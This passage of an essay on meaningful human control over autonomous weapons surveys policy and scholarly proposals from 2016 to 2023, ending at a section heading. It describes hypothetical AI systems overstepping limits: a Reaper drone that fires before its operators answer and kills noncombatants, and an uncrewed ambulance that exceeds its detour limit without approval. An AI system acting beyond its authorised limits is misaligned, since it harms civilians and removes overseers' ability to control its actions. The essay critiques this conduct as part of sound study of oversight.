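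They did not extend this flexibility to the decision to attack. In their view, orders from a senior headquarters do not establish control over attacks on the ground, and a weapon may not go from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to. Good design and testing better inform the commander's judgement but cannot replace it.

Horowitz and Scharre noted that a person might exercise control by writing the rules of engagement, ordering a particular attack, or designing the weapon, but they left open which of these levels the standard should apply to. So by 2016 both papers treated design, testing and training as part of human control. The remaining disagreement was whether this earlier work could replace a human decision on each attack.

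The American delegation preferred to speak of judgement because it wanted a standard that also covered work done before a weapon is used. Meier told the 2016 meeting that the relationship between people and machine extends through a weapon's development and use and "is not limited to the moment of a decision to engage a target". In a later statement that Firlej and Taeihagh quote, the delegation argued that an operator who approves every strike by reflex has control but exercises little judgement, while people can exercise judgement through automation. Article 36 also thought a person's approval was not enough by itself, but it described reflexive approval as control that is not meaningful.

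Campaigners meant something narrower by control. Members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) called for human control over the selection of targets and over every individual attack. But in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, the law scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) showed that governments could support the phrase "meaningful human control" while meaning different things by it. She imagined three states that all endorse it. One requires a person to approve each action, another requires a person who can veto it, and the third accepts the original programming as enough. An observer at the 2014 United Nations meeting reported that an American delegate had implied much the same as the third.

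Crootof thought some vagueness was useful because states often agree on a principle before they agree on its details. She still wanted a minimum requirement that nobody interpret the phrase in a way that weakens the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. This would protect civilians from a harmful interpretation but would not settle which of her three states was right.

### One munition, any radar in a set area

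Suppose a crew launches a munition to destroy any hostile air-defence radar it finds in a set area over the next two hours. The munition has one warhead, and nobody can recall it.

Under the directive, the munition's class depends on what the crew knows. If scouts have located one radar and the crew fires the munition so that its seeker will probably detect only that radar, it is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If the crew knows only that the enemy may have radars there, it is autonomous, unless "every radar in this area" counts as a specific target group that the crew has selected.

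The 2012 text does not define such a group. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Harpy as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. It also notes that the Pentagon's current examples, such as a "particular formation of enemy tanks", suggest a group with definite members. This reading is more sensible, because otherwise a crew could turn any type of target into a selected group by drawing a line on a map, and hardly any weapon would count as autonomous.

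This munition has to go through the senior review. The directive's glossary includes anti-radiation weapons under electronic attack, but the exemption for electronic attack covers only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, and this munition blows up its target. It could pass the review, since the directive doesn't require a person to choose the particular radar. The officials would have to decide whether choosing the signal library, the area and the time limit amounts to an appropriate level of judgement, and the directive sets no threshold for that.

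Article 36's standard gives a less clear result. The launch is a positive action by a person, and the commander can be held accountable for it. The difficulty is that the crew knows in general why the munition would attack a radar, but not which radar it will attack or whether that radar will be in an empty field or beside a block of flats. This matters little if the area is small and scouts have just searched it, but a great deal if the area is large and the enemy's radars are mobile.

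The ban on going from one attack to the next does not apply to a munition that can strike only once, but it could apply to a salvo or to a drone that carries several missiles. Roff and Moyes recognised that autonomous weapons might hit widely scattered objects of one type, and that commanders would then know less about the surroundings of each. They did not say how far apart the objects could be.

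In one passage, Article 36 requires human judgement about an attack on "that specific military objective at that time". Read literally, this rules out the radar munition, because there may be no specific radar to judge at launch. But in the same paper Article 36 denies that the law imposes a very narrow limit, and accepts that an attack on a group of fighting vehicles might be reasonable if the commander knows the area they are in. By that reasoning, the munition is acceptable over a small, well-understood area but becomes unacceptable at some point as the area grows.

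The elements Horowitz and Scharre propose would probably allow it, as long as the crew understands the signal library and knows what else is transmitting. Their examples give only limited support for this, because a person has already picked the target for most of the missiles they discuss.

The two formulas differ most when a commander wants to widen an unmodified munition's search area from ten kilometres across to a hundred. The directive requires no new senior review if the wider search is consistent with the munition's testing and approval, though the commander must still take appropriate care. Under Article 36's standard, the wider search could mean that the munition is no longer under meaningful human control.

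## 2017 to 2019: control spread over the weapon's life cycle

By 2016 both sides in the argument over human control counted design, testing and training as part of that control. Over the next three years several governments began to describe control as the product of decisions that many people make at different stages of a weapon's life cycle. They did so mainly in papers for the United Nations expert group, which took over the talks on autonomous weapons in 2017, as Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin recount in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*.

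### Touchpoints

A touchpoint is a stage at which people can affect what a weapon will later do. In a March 2018 briefing, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) asked governments to identify the touchpoints where they could ensure the necessary human control. In April, the expert group's chair listed four: research and development; testing, evaluation and review; deployment, command and control; and use, including the power to abort.

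Britain developed the idea further that August in *Human Machine Touchpoints*, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper by Boardman and McNeish from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, reproduces its main diagram, nicknamed the "sunrise". The inner layer divides a weapon's life cycle, including the targeting of attacks, into six stages. The second layer gives examples of what people do at each stage, and the third shows wider influences such as regulation and technical standards. The diagram is meant to show that many people contribute to control, at different times and with different degrees of influence. It does not specify how much control is enough.

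British statements at the 2018 meetings, collected in PAX's *Crunch Time* (2019), were firmer in places. Britain held that a person must direct lethal force and that the law always requires some minimum of human control. But it defined control as the ability to "influence decisions on the use of lethal force", which would include an engineer setting a matching threshold years before a war. Britain also asked the group to work out which parts of mission planning and execution a machine could take over under other safeguards.

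Richard Moyes of Article 36 found in *From “pink eyed terminators” to a clear-eyed response* (2020) that British statements, read together, base control on limits to the target profile, to the time and place in which a weapon operates, and to the number of times it can apply force. They also require that operators be able to understand how the weapon functions. Moyes agreed with nearly all of this, but he objected that Britain presented these limits as requirements of existing law, although other governments may read the law differently.

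Some governments were moving in the same direction. PAX quotes Switzerland as calling control over the delivery of force "just one element", complemented by control built into design and development. The Swiss still thought that people had to make the value judgements the law requires, at least for now. Sweden objected to the demand that weapons remain under control at all times, because existing weapons such as its RBS15 anti-ship missile do not. It added that submarines avoid constant contact with their base because an enemy might detect it. Poland disagreed, and wanted people to be able to intervene after activation and switch the weapon off.

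The United States discussed the chair's four touchpoints in an August 2018 paper and recommended treating them together. For example, engineers might solve in the laboratory a problem that crews discover in use, and new rules of engagement might address a problem discovered during development. The aim at every touchpoint was for machines to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. A strike can fail to do this even if it hits an authorised target. If the two sides agree a ceasefire after a commander authorises an attack, the strike that follows is an unintended engagement.

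The United States also repeated a point from a paper it submitted in 2017, that the weapon itself does not need to be programmed to make legal assessments. People can make those assessments beforehand and set the weapon's limits accordingly. If commanders judge that an enemy headquarters complex is a military objective, they can confine a weapon to that complex and treat its use much like artillery fire on the same area. Or engineers can give the weapon a sensor that detects a signal civilian objects generally do not emit.

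The American delegation still preferred "judgement" to "control". It argued that control has never been an end in itself in the law of armed conflict, and that people sometimes achieve their aims by giving up control. Its example was an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and hands it back after the danger passes. The example works because no pilot wants to hit the ground, so engineers can build that intention into the software permanently. But a commander's wish to strike a particular object can change within minutes, as the ceasefire case shows.

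### Australia's paper and the eleven principles

In 2019 Australia submitted a paper titled *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, according to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*, to accompany its 2018 paper on how it conducts weapons reviews. The phrase "system of control" implies that armed forces control a weapon through their procedures as a whole, so no single officer has to hold all the control at one moment.

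Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) treats the Australian paper as an attempt to connect broad principles with daily practice. Governments usually lack the link between the two, which is a structure for applying the principles and a legal standard for measuring performance within that structure. The United Kingdom later grouped the Australian paper with its own and the American one as accounts of national practice in developing and using weapons. That description is fair, but a government does not accept a duty to continue a practice by describing it.

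In November 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted eleven guiding principles. According to Article 36 (2019), ten of them dated from the end of 2018 and paragraph (c) was new. Under the principles, people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, since they cannot transfer accountability to a machine, and governments should consider this responsibility across the weapon's entire life cycle. The principles also cover weapons reviews and the need for a responsible chain of human command.

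Under paragraph (c), what diplomats call human-machine interaction can take various forms and come at various stages of the weapon's life cycle, as long as it ensures that use of the weapon complies with international law. The amount required depends on the operational context and on what the weapon can do. Moyes thought this paragraph deserved the most attention in later talks.

None of the eleven principles mentions meaningful human control or requires a person to approve an attack. All three of Rebecca Crootof's imaginary states could have signed them, including the one that considers the original programming sufficient, provided it believed that its programming ensured lawful use. States could easily agree on the life cycle partly because the agreement did not commit them to control at any particular stage. France and Germany, which had proposed a political declaration in 2018, then presented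 the principles as such a declaration through the Alliance for Multilateralism, a group of states.

### Ekelhof and the pilot in the rain

Merel Ekelhof, then a doctoral researcher at VU University Amsterdam who studied how armed forces choose targets, also supported the idea that control is spread among many people. She explained NATO's six-phase targeting process at a session for delegates in April 2018, according to Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship* (2018). In her US Naval War College Review article *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), she argued that any analysis of meaningful human control should start from these targeting practices.

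In 2019, Ekelhof gave the example of a fighter pilot who is to bomb a military compound on an overcast night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, the recommended mix of weapons, the intended points of impact and a weather forecast. Specialists have already checked this information, and lawyers and military experts have approved the target.

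The mission then has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The navigation systems of the aircraft and its bombs already hold the coordinates, so finding the target means flying to the area from which the bombs can reach it. The pilot cannot see the compound and relies on the onboard systems and the earlier checks to confirm that it is the right one. The pilot also cannot improve on the estimate of civilian harm. The computer suggests when to release the bombs, the pilot authorises the release, and the bombs steer themselves by GPS. In such weather the pilot may not be able to tell what the bombs have hit, and somebody on the ground may have to find out.

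The pilot takes the last positive action but contributes very little of the judgement behind the strike. Other people decided that the compound was a lawful target and that the expected harm was acceptable. Ekelhof concludes that the pilot was never the sole controller, and that it makes more sense to ask whether the military organisation controls the use of force.

This is a good argument against any standard based only on the last person to press a button. It is less relevant to autonomous weapons, because in the example people have chosen a specific compound and estimated the harm to civilians around it. They could not do the same for a radar that nobody has located yet.

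Another scholar, Roorda, went further, concluding that autonomous weapons can remain under sufficient control without an operator at the moment of attack if commanders follow procedures like NATO's when deciding to deploy them. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) call this the Dutch or "wider loop" approach and reject it as too permissive. They also object to any single formula for control across all weapons and uses, because such formulas turn out either too permissive or too restrictive.

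### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) agree with Roorda that a person can control an event from a distance in space and time, but they deny that following procedures is enough. They propose two conditions, tracking and tracing, that any system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. A person whose fear of open spaces keeps them from helping someone in the street recognises the reason to help but cannot act on it, so their way of deciding does not respond to reasons as the theory requires. Under hypnosis or brainwashing, a person's way of deciding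 is not their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to machines by treating an autonomous weapon as part of the means by which people decide and act.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test, adapted from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, is how the system would behave if the facts were different. A system that looks for children at a target passes if it would report them when they are there and would not report them when they are absent. A system can give correct answers and still fail this test. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies without error, but it did so by looking for snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

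Tracking is an unusual kind of control. Engineers normally look at the causal connection between a controller and a machine, but *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes tracking as "a more abstract coordination" between the machine's behaviour and people's reasons. These people may be designers or lawmakers as well as the operator.

Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. That person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to drive safely when the crash happens, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving.

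Both conditions can be applied to a munition that searches a set area for hostile air-defence radars. The commander has two reasons that bear on an attack: to destroy the radars and to spare civilians. The munition tracks the first reason fairly well, because it attacks only if it detects a signal that matches its library. It does not track the second, because its sensor registers only radio signals. If a family were sheltering beside a radar, the munition would attack even though the commander would want to hold fire. Planners could compensate by using the munition only where there are no civilians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow such solutions, giving the example of separate lanes for driverless cars that cannot cope with cyclists.

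Suppose the library confuses a certain civilian radar with a military one. The engineer who compiled it knows this but assumes that allowing for it is the commander's job. The commander accepts responsibility for the launch but believes the library is reliable. Tracing fails because nobody both understands the weapon and feels answerable for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case of this form and conclude that it leaves a responsibility gap, even though nobody intended to misuse the weapon.

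They doubted in 2018 that rules alone would enable commanders to meet either requirement. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia tribunal, had listed what a general would need to consider before using such a weapon. The list includes its accuracy compared with crewed weapons, its ability to comply with the law in the place where it would be used, how much supervision the mission needs, whether staff could deactivate it at once, whether an enemy could tamper with the software, and how well its operators are trained. Commanders who rely on computers may also come to feel less responsible for the consequences.

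Tracing is the more useful of the two conditions for a defence ministry, because an inspector can ask named people what they know and what they think they are answerable for. Tracking depends on which reasons count and how reliably the weapon must respond to them, and the two philosophers leave both questions to be settled case by case. Meeting both conditions does not make an attack right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has meaningful human control over it, in their account, and is guilty.

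### Cummings and certification

In a 2019 article in Technology and Society, Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed replacing the phrase "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification". She based her argument on two attacks that went wrong.

In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft dropped a GPS-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It killed three Chinese journalists and injured more than 20 people. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process missed the mistake.

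On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq came upon two US Army Black Hawk helicopters. The pilots mistook them for Iraqi Hind helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on an American radar aircraft had given the Black Hawks permission to enter the zone, but the controller talking to the fighters from the same aircraft did not know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the loss.

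Cummings distinguishes between fixed, known targets and those that emerge during a mission. Planners spend days or weeks on a fixed target, a senior official approves it with legal advice, and the pilot mainly has to bring the bomb to the right point in the sky. The most meaningful control comes at final approval, so a Tomahawk cruise missile can replace the pilot without much loss of meaningful control. With a moving, unidentified target, somebody has to judge what it is under time pressure, which people do badly, but in 2019 machines did it worse. Image-recognition software that could identify a school bus on the road failed when the bus lay on its side, and vehicles on a battlefield are often in odd positions.

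She therefore wanted certification at two levels. At the strategic level, people would certify that a target is legitimate and state the conditions under which it remains so. At the design level, the maker and the armed forces would prove by rigorous testing that the weapon is secure against hacking and can identify and engage such targets better than people could in similar circumstances. She thought people should keep finding moving targets until a weapon passed, and that if one ever did, armed forces would have a duty to use it. She also wanted the United States to stop shielding manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents.

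Cummings's examples support part of this. In the Black Hawk case, as on the Vincennes, trained people at the scene misidentified their target. The embassy case fits less well, because the failure was at the strategic level. Certifying the bomb would have made no difference, because the error was in the coordinates. She accepts that people make mistakes at this level but considers the line of accountability "quite clear". It looks less clear in this case, where the coordinates came from a spy agency, the maps were bad and a review missed the error.

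Testing is the harder problem because, as Cummings admits, engineers did not know how to predict when image-recognition software would fail, or how to test for it. A standard that no one can yet measure is in effect a temporary ban. Cummings intends something close to that for learning systems that hunt moving targets, so her position is stricter in practice than her paper's title suggests.

### Embedded judgement and the nine stages

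Later writers have turned the life-cycle idea into advice for particular people. In a scenario for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco describes a Reaper drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that they will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. It requests permission to strike from its operators. They are still deliberating when the drone fires, with one second left, and kills six noncombatants. Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had control, because somebody designed the drone to fire without a reply and a planner allowed it to strike by itself in remote areas.

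Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, which summarises a three-part series from 2025 in the journal International Law Studies, assigns the work to three groups:

- Developers choose the training data, the learning method and the interface. If lawyers are absent at this stage, technical staff in effect decide how the weapon will comply with the law.
- Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, and set its area, duration and types of target. They need to know how it can fail, but they do not need to write code, just as they do not need to know the physics of a bomb.
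- Operators guide the weapon, watch it and end an engagement that is going wrong. They may be tired or overloaded, or trust the machine too much, and in some ways they have the least control of the three.

"Embedded" means that people's earlier judgements still shape the weapon's behaviour when nobody is intervening. The article mainly calls for governments to specify who exercises judgement, where and when.

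*Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit from the AutoPractices Project at the University of Southern Denmark, goes into more detail. It covers all military AI, including software that only advises people. Ingvild Bode, who co-wrote the study of air-defence weapons with Watts, leads the project. Her team collected practices from 49 people in technical, military, legal and political work, through a survey, interviews and workshops. The toolkit arranges the results by a nine-stage life cycle from the engineering body IEEE, with the seventh and eighth stages treated together.

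| Stage | Examples of recommended practice |
|---|---|
| 1. Before development | Set objectives and boundaries, and identify uses for which AI is unsuitable. |
| 2. Research and development | Record biases and limits in the training data, and involve users in designing the interface. |
| 3. Procurement | Ask users how much human intervention the system needs. |
| 4. Testing | Test the interface, use independent audits, and do not rely on sellers' claims. |
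| 5. Education and training | Teach people to cross-check outputs and to notice when the system is failing. |
| 6. Political and strategic decisions | Explain the system's benefits and limits to political leaders without hype. |
| 7 and 8. Command and tactical use | Keep the system to the circumstances its planners anticipated, and log the targeting process. |
| 9. Review, reuse or retirement | Compare results with the original risk assessment, tell developers, and retest after updates. |

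The toolkit uses the term "human agency" rather than "control". People have agency when they can understand and reasonably foresee what the system will do, deliberate and decide in time, and act in a way that affects its use. These conditions are close to those Bode and Watts had set for the operator of an air-defence weapon, but the toolkit applies them to everyone involved in the life cycle. Some participants said the definition still seemed to be about the moment of use, though most of their own suggestions concerned the early stages.

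The toolkit is based on its participants' experience and does not measure whether armed forces that follow the practices make fewer mistakes. It notes that defence organisations already apply many of these practices to other systems. It is useful because it turns a principle such as paragraph (c) into questions that somebody can answer. For example, a government that claims to exercise control at the testing stage can say whether it tested the interface and who audited the result.

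### When everyone has a share

Campaigners feared from the start that if control belonged to everyone in the life cycle, nobody might have enough of it to prevent a bad attack. In April 2018 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) repeated its demand for human control over each individual attack and asked governments to prohibit weapons without it. Its briefing a month earlier had used the language of touchpoints, so the campaign did not object to looking at earlier stages, but it wanted those stages to support a decision on each attack. Governments could use the same language to leave that decision out.

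Trabucco calls the difficulty of assigning responsibility among so many people the problem of "many hands". In her Modern War Institute article, she does not claim that all the stages together amount to meaningful human control. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) warn in *Meaningful human control* that when many people deal with an AI system, responsibility can become so diffuse that none of them feels morally engaged. Responsibility was also widely spread when a Patriot shot down the Tornado in 2003, and the British inquiry's published summary blamed no individual.

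Governments reply that people remain responsible whatever the machine does. The United States argued in 2018 that machines are not moral agents who come between a person and the result, so commanders and operators are responsible for how they use a weapon even if they cannot control it manually. The United Kingdom told the expert group in 2023 that it builds in accountability throughout the weapon's life cycle, from concept to the decision to deploy. In 2018 it had called for a record of who made each decision and how they assessed the weapon's suitability for a particular theatre.

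These replies concern who must answer for the harm afterwards, which is a separate matter from whether courts could hold anyone liable. They do not show that anyone could have prevented the harm. A commander may be formally responsible for a launch yet have no way of knowing that the signal library is wrong. Boardman and McNeish report that the expert group has discussed "nominal human control", in which people are present mainly to satisfy a policy or to take the blame. The phrase usually describes operators, but it applies equally to a commander who takes formal responsibility for a weapon she does not understand.

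Philosophers and engineers have a better answer, which is to set conditions on how responsibility is shared. Tracing requires that at least one person both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that people's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. Under this rule, nobody could assign full responsibility to an operator who has three seconds to respond, or to an engineer who has no say over where the weapon is deployed.

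Boardman and McNeish also point out that control in advance may be the only kind available when an enemy jams communications, an attack comes too fast for people to respond, or there are more weapons than people can supervise. That is a strong reason to take the early stages seriously, but control in advance may still be inadequate in those conditions. If it is, a government that wants human control cannot deploy the weapon.

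The conditions also have to work before an attack. With a full record of decisions, the Tornado inquiry might have learned more quickly who chose such a broad profile for anti-radiation missiles. But to save the crew, someone who knew the profile was too broad would have needed the authority to narrow it, or to stop the battery from relying on it, before the aircraft returned.

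## 2020 to 2023: how limits set in advance are meant to work

To prevent a bad attack, people need limits that they can set before launch and that will hold afterwards. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC looked for such limits at a workshop in June 2019, where experts worked through fictional but realistic uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air. No single combination of limits suited every case, so *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) set out a method for choosing one.

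The method starts with the person who uses the weapon in a particular attack. This person cannot know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when, but they must have "reasonable certainty about the effects" in the place where it will operate, and must exercise their own judgement over the attack. A limit is useful if it helps them meet these two requirements.

### Three kinds of limit

Boulanin and colleagues distinguish limits on the weapon, on its environment, and on how people work with it. Suppose a brigade wants a loitering munition to find and destroy enemy rocket launchers mounted on lorries. Its planners can limit the weapon by narrowing the target profile, setting a boundary and a time limit, choosing a small warhead, and marking schools and hospitals it must not strike. Engineers can add fail-safes that make the munition return, shut down or destroy itself if it malfunctions or crosses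 its boundary.

These limits need no contact with the munition after launch, so they still work if an enemy jams its radio link. But planners can use only the settings that engineers have built in. A target profile also describes how a target appears to a sensor, so a weapon using even a very narrow profile will not detect that a launcher's crew has just surrendered.

The brigade can also choose or change the munition's surroundings. It might send the munition only to a stretch of desert without civilian traffic, or close a road and warn drivers away. Armed forces already do something similar at sea and in the air when they declare exclusion zones. Controlling the surroundings is much harder in a town. Boulanin and colleagues also mention that on land, armies fenced minefields and put up warning signs, but this did not protect civilians well enough, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel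 mines.

Finally, somebody can watch the munition and stop it. That person needs a radio link, a display that shows the target and what is around it, and time to react. The delay between a command and the weapon's response can be anything from milliseconds to minutes. People are also poor supervisors of reliable machines, because the more they trust a machine, the less closely they watch it. Two researchers on military robots, Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, proposed a formula for the number of people needed to supervise such machines safely:

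people = vehicles + payloads on those vehicles + 1 safety officer

By this formula, one munition with one payload needs three people, and fifty such munitions need 101. An armed force that buys autonomous weapons to save on personnel is unlikely to provide that many.

| Kind of limit | What people settle before launch | What they must keep doing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| On the weapon | Target profile, boundary, time limit, warhead, fail-safes | Nothing, unless the crew can change the settings by radio |
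| On the environment | Choice of area, exclusion zones, barriers, warnings | Keep civilians out and notice changes |
| On how people work with the weapon | Interface, radio link, crew training, rules for stepping in | Watch the weapon, veto strikes, switch it off |

Boulanin and colleagues expect users to need all three kinds of limit in most situations, and to rely more on one when another is weak. For instance, if planners expect jamming, they cannot count on supervision and have to tighten the profile and the fail-safes. A weapon aimed at objects might not need supervision in a few cases where the other limits already rule out danger to civilians. A weapon aimed at people would probably always need a person involved, since a fighter can surrender or be wounded at any moment.

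### Why the launch decision still matters

The experts at the workshop disagreed about what the limits are for. Some saw them as a remedy for immature technology and thought armed forces could relax them as weapons improved. Others thought the law would always require people to make the judgements about an attack, however good the weapon. Both groups accepted the three kinds of limit as a minimum.

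Boulanin and colleagues share the second view. They objected that diplomats discussing the life cycle tended to treat it as a sequence of stages in which control at each stage counts equally. An engineer who defines a target profile cannot know which road the munition will search five years later, or who will be driving on it. In their view, decisions at earlier stages therefore cannot replace control measures at the point of use.

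The earlier stages still matter. Boulanin and colleagues want designers to work backwards from the attack. If a commander will need to call off the munition, the buyer has to specify a radio link and an interface that shows when something is going wrong. Before accepting the weapon, the armed forces should test whether real users can understand it and intervene successfully. Hawley found that Patriot's testers had treated the crew's performance as secondary.

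In May 2021 the ICRC went further and called for new binding rules. It wanted states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and to ban the use of any autonomous weapon against people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use. It also proposed requiring human supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. The United Nations draft text later included similar limits.

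The ban on attacking people is fairly clear. The ban on unpredictable weapons needs a threshold, because every autonomous weapon is unpredictable to some degree, as Boulanin and colleagues accept. Even a weapon that follows fixed rules can have different effects depending on what it encounters. A regulator would have to decide how much uncertainty is too much and how to measure it.

### Amoroso and Tamburrini's default rule

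The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini had already proposed a stricter way to match control to circumstances. As the previous section noted, they reject any single formula for all weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, use five levels of control adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
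2. Software suggests targets, and a person chooses one.
3. Software selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks targets, while a person supervises and can override it.
5. Software selects and attacks targets within a mission set at activation, and people have no further part.

Every weapon would have to operate at level 1 or 2 unless states had agreed on an exception. An exception would depend on what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works. At every level, human control has to prevent a malfunction from harming protected people, ensure that a court can hold someone responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes life-and-death decisions.

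Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest level 4 for purely defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, which shoot down rockets and shells. Level 3 could be enough for an attack on a target that people chose during planning, since the operator need only confirm that nothing relevant has changed. They would also require at least level 3 for sentry guns on the Korean border because, although there may be no civilians there, somebody still has to check whether a soldier is wounded or surrendering. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm counts in favour of level 1 or 2.

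The brigade's munition loiters, searches for targets nobody has chosen, and recognises them by learned features. It would have to operate at level 1 or 2, so a person would pick every launcher. A weapon at any of the first three levels is not autonomous in the usual sense, and none of the suggested exceptions reaches level 5. The scheme is therefore close to a ban on autonomous weapons with an exception for supervised defence. The ICRC's proposal is more permissive because it would allow a munition to hunt hostile military radars within tight limits.

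The advantage of this default is that governments that want less control must justify it. The rules also cover unforeseen kinds of weapons. But a level describes only a person's formal role, and an operator at level 2 or 3 may approve the software's choices without scrutiny.

Amoroso and Tamburrini try to prevent this through training and design. Operators would learn where the weapon tends to fail, and the interface would explain why the software proposes a target and give them information they can understand. They acknowledged in 2019 that engineers could not yet reliably provide such explanations for systems based on deep learning. They also call for verification but don't work out how it would function. This gap is serious because a software change could move the same munition from level 3 to level 5, and other governments would have little chance of noticing.

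### Orders written in advance

Requiring a person to approve each target does not help if a weapon acts too fast for anyone to follow, or does so little for so long that its supervisor stops paying attention. In *Meaningful Human Command*, the Australian philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt (2023) therefore asks whether a commander could make the necessary decisions beforehand. She proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients set out the treatment they would want if they became unable to decide.

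To prepare one, a commander would work with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would run possible missions in simulation at a speed people can follow, slowing down a cyber defence that reacts almost instantly or speeding up a long undersea patrol. The commander would then sign a directive that covers:

- what the system can do and where it is vulnerable
- the terrain and weather in which it has proved reliable
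- the missions and actions it may carry out
- the legal rules that apply, and the commander's aims and tolerance of risk
- who is responsible for which functions
- safety procedures, recovery of damaged equipment, and the records the system must keep

The directive for the brigade's munition might list the roads the munition may search, the hours when it may search them, and what it must do if dust obscures its camera.

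The commander has to understand all this well enough to foresee what the system might do. Devitt compares a commander who receives only selected facts to a patient who consents on misleading information, and concludes that neither has decided freely. The directive would also help with what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracing, because it names a person who claims to understand the weapon and accepts responsibility for it. Devitt adds that more senior commanders should understand the directives of the forces under them and accept ultimate responsibility. A signature proves less if people come to complete the directive out of habit, a danger she notes in the medical case.

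Medical directives have a poor record, as Devitt admits. They have helped some patients with dementia and some elderly New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic, but considerable evidence suggests they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition can change quickly, and a conversation beforehand rarely covers everything that might happen. Devitt hopes military directives could do better because engineers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and a machine will not change its mind about the agreement.

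That solves only part of the problem. Medical directives fail largely because circumstances turn out differently from what people expected, and this happens in war too. A doctor who sees that a directive does not fit can ask the family or use her own judgement, but a munition out of radio contact can only follow its engineers' instructions. The patient also accepts risks to their own body, whereas the commander mostly accepts risks to other people.

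Devitt argues that any autonomous weapon whose use is justified should have a directive, not that having one makes a weapon acceptable. Her easier examples are a robot searching tunnels for trapped miners and a torpedo sent to disable a ship. Both have a narrow task in surroundings that people can describe fairly well beforehand. The idea is most convincing in such cases, where the limits proposed by Boulanin and colleagues also work best.

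### Command by intent

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use Devitt's phrase with a different meaning. They base it on mission command, in which a commander explains a mission's purpose, intended result and limits, then lets subordinates decide how to achieve that result. They want to treat a machine as a subordinate of this kind. In their view, the alternative, "meaningful human control", requires too much supervision and gives up much of the benefit of autonomy.

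Hepworth and colleagues give a fictional worked example that involves an ambulance rather than a weapon. A commander tells an uncrewed ground vehicle to take a wounded soldier to a field hospital by a partly hidden route. If a detour will add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 per cent. The vehicle is in a radio dead zone, so the message it sends does not arrive. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves this later. They present this as a success because the vehicle served the commander's wider aim.

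The ambulance's software relaxed a limit when nobody could object, which is sensible for an ambulance but would be dangerous in a weapon. Boulanin and colleagues instead recommend fail-safes that make a weapon stop or return if it leaves its permitted conditions. If the brigade's munition could cross its boundary because the commander wanted the launchers destroyed, the boundary would no longer give anyone reasonable certainty about what the munition might hit.

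Hepworth and colleagues say their approach covers weapons as well as other military AI. They aim to shape a machine's choices through constraints and preferences, without trying to predict everything it will do. Engineers would still have to express a commander's intent in a form that software can apply, and researchers would need to measure whether the machine and the commander share an understanding of the mission. Until both are possible, Hepworth and colleagues have a better case for delegating transport than for delegating attacks.

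### Weapons review when the software changes

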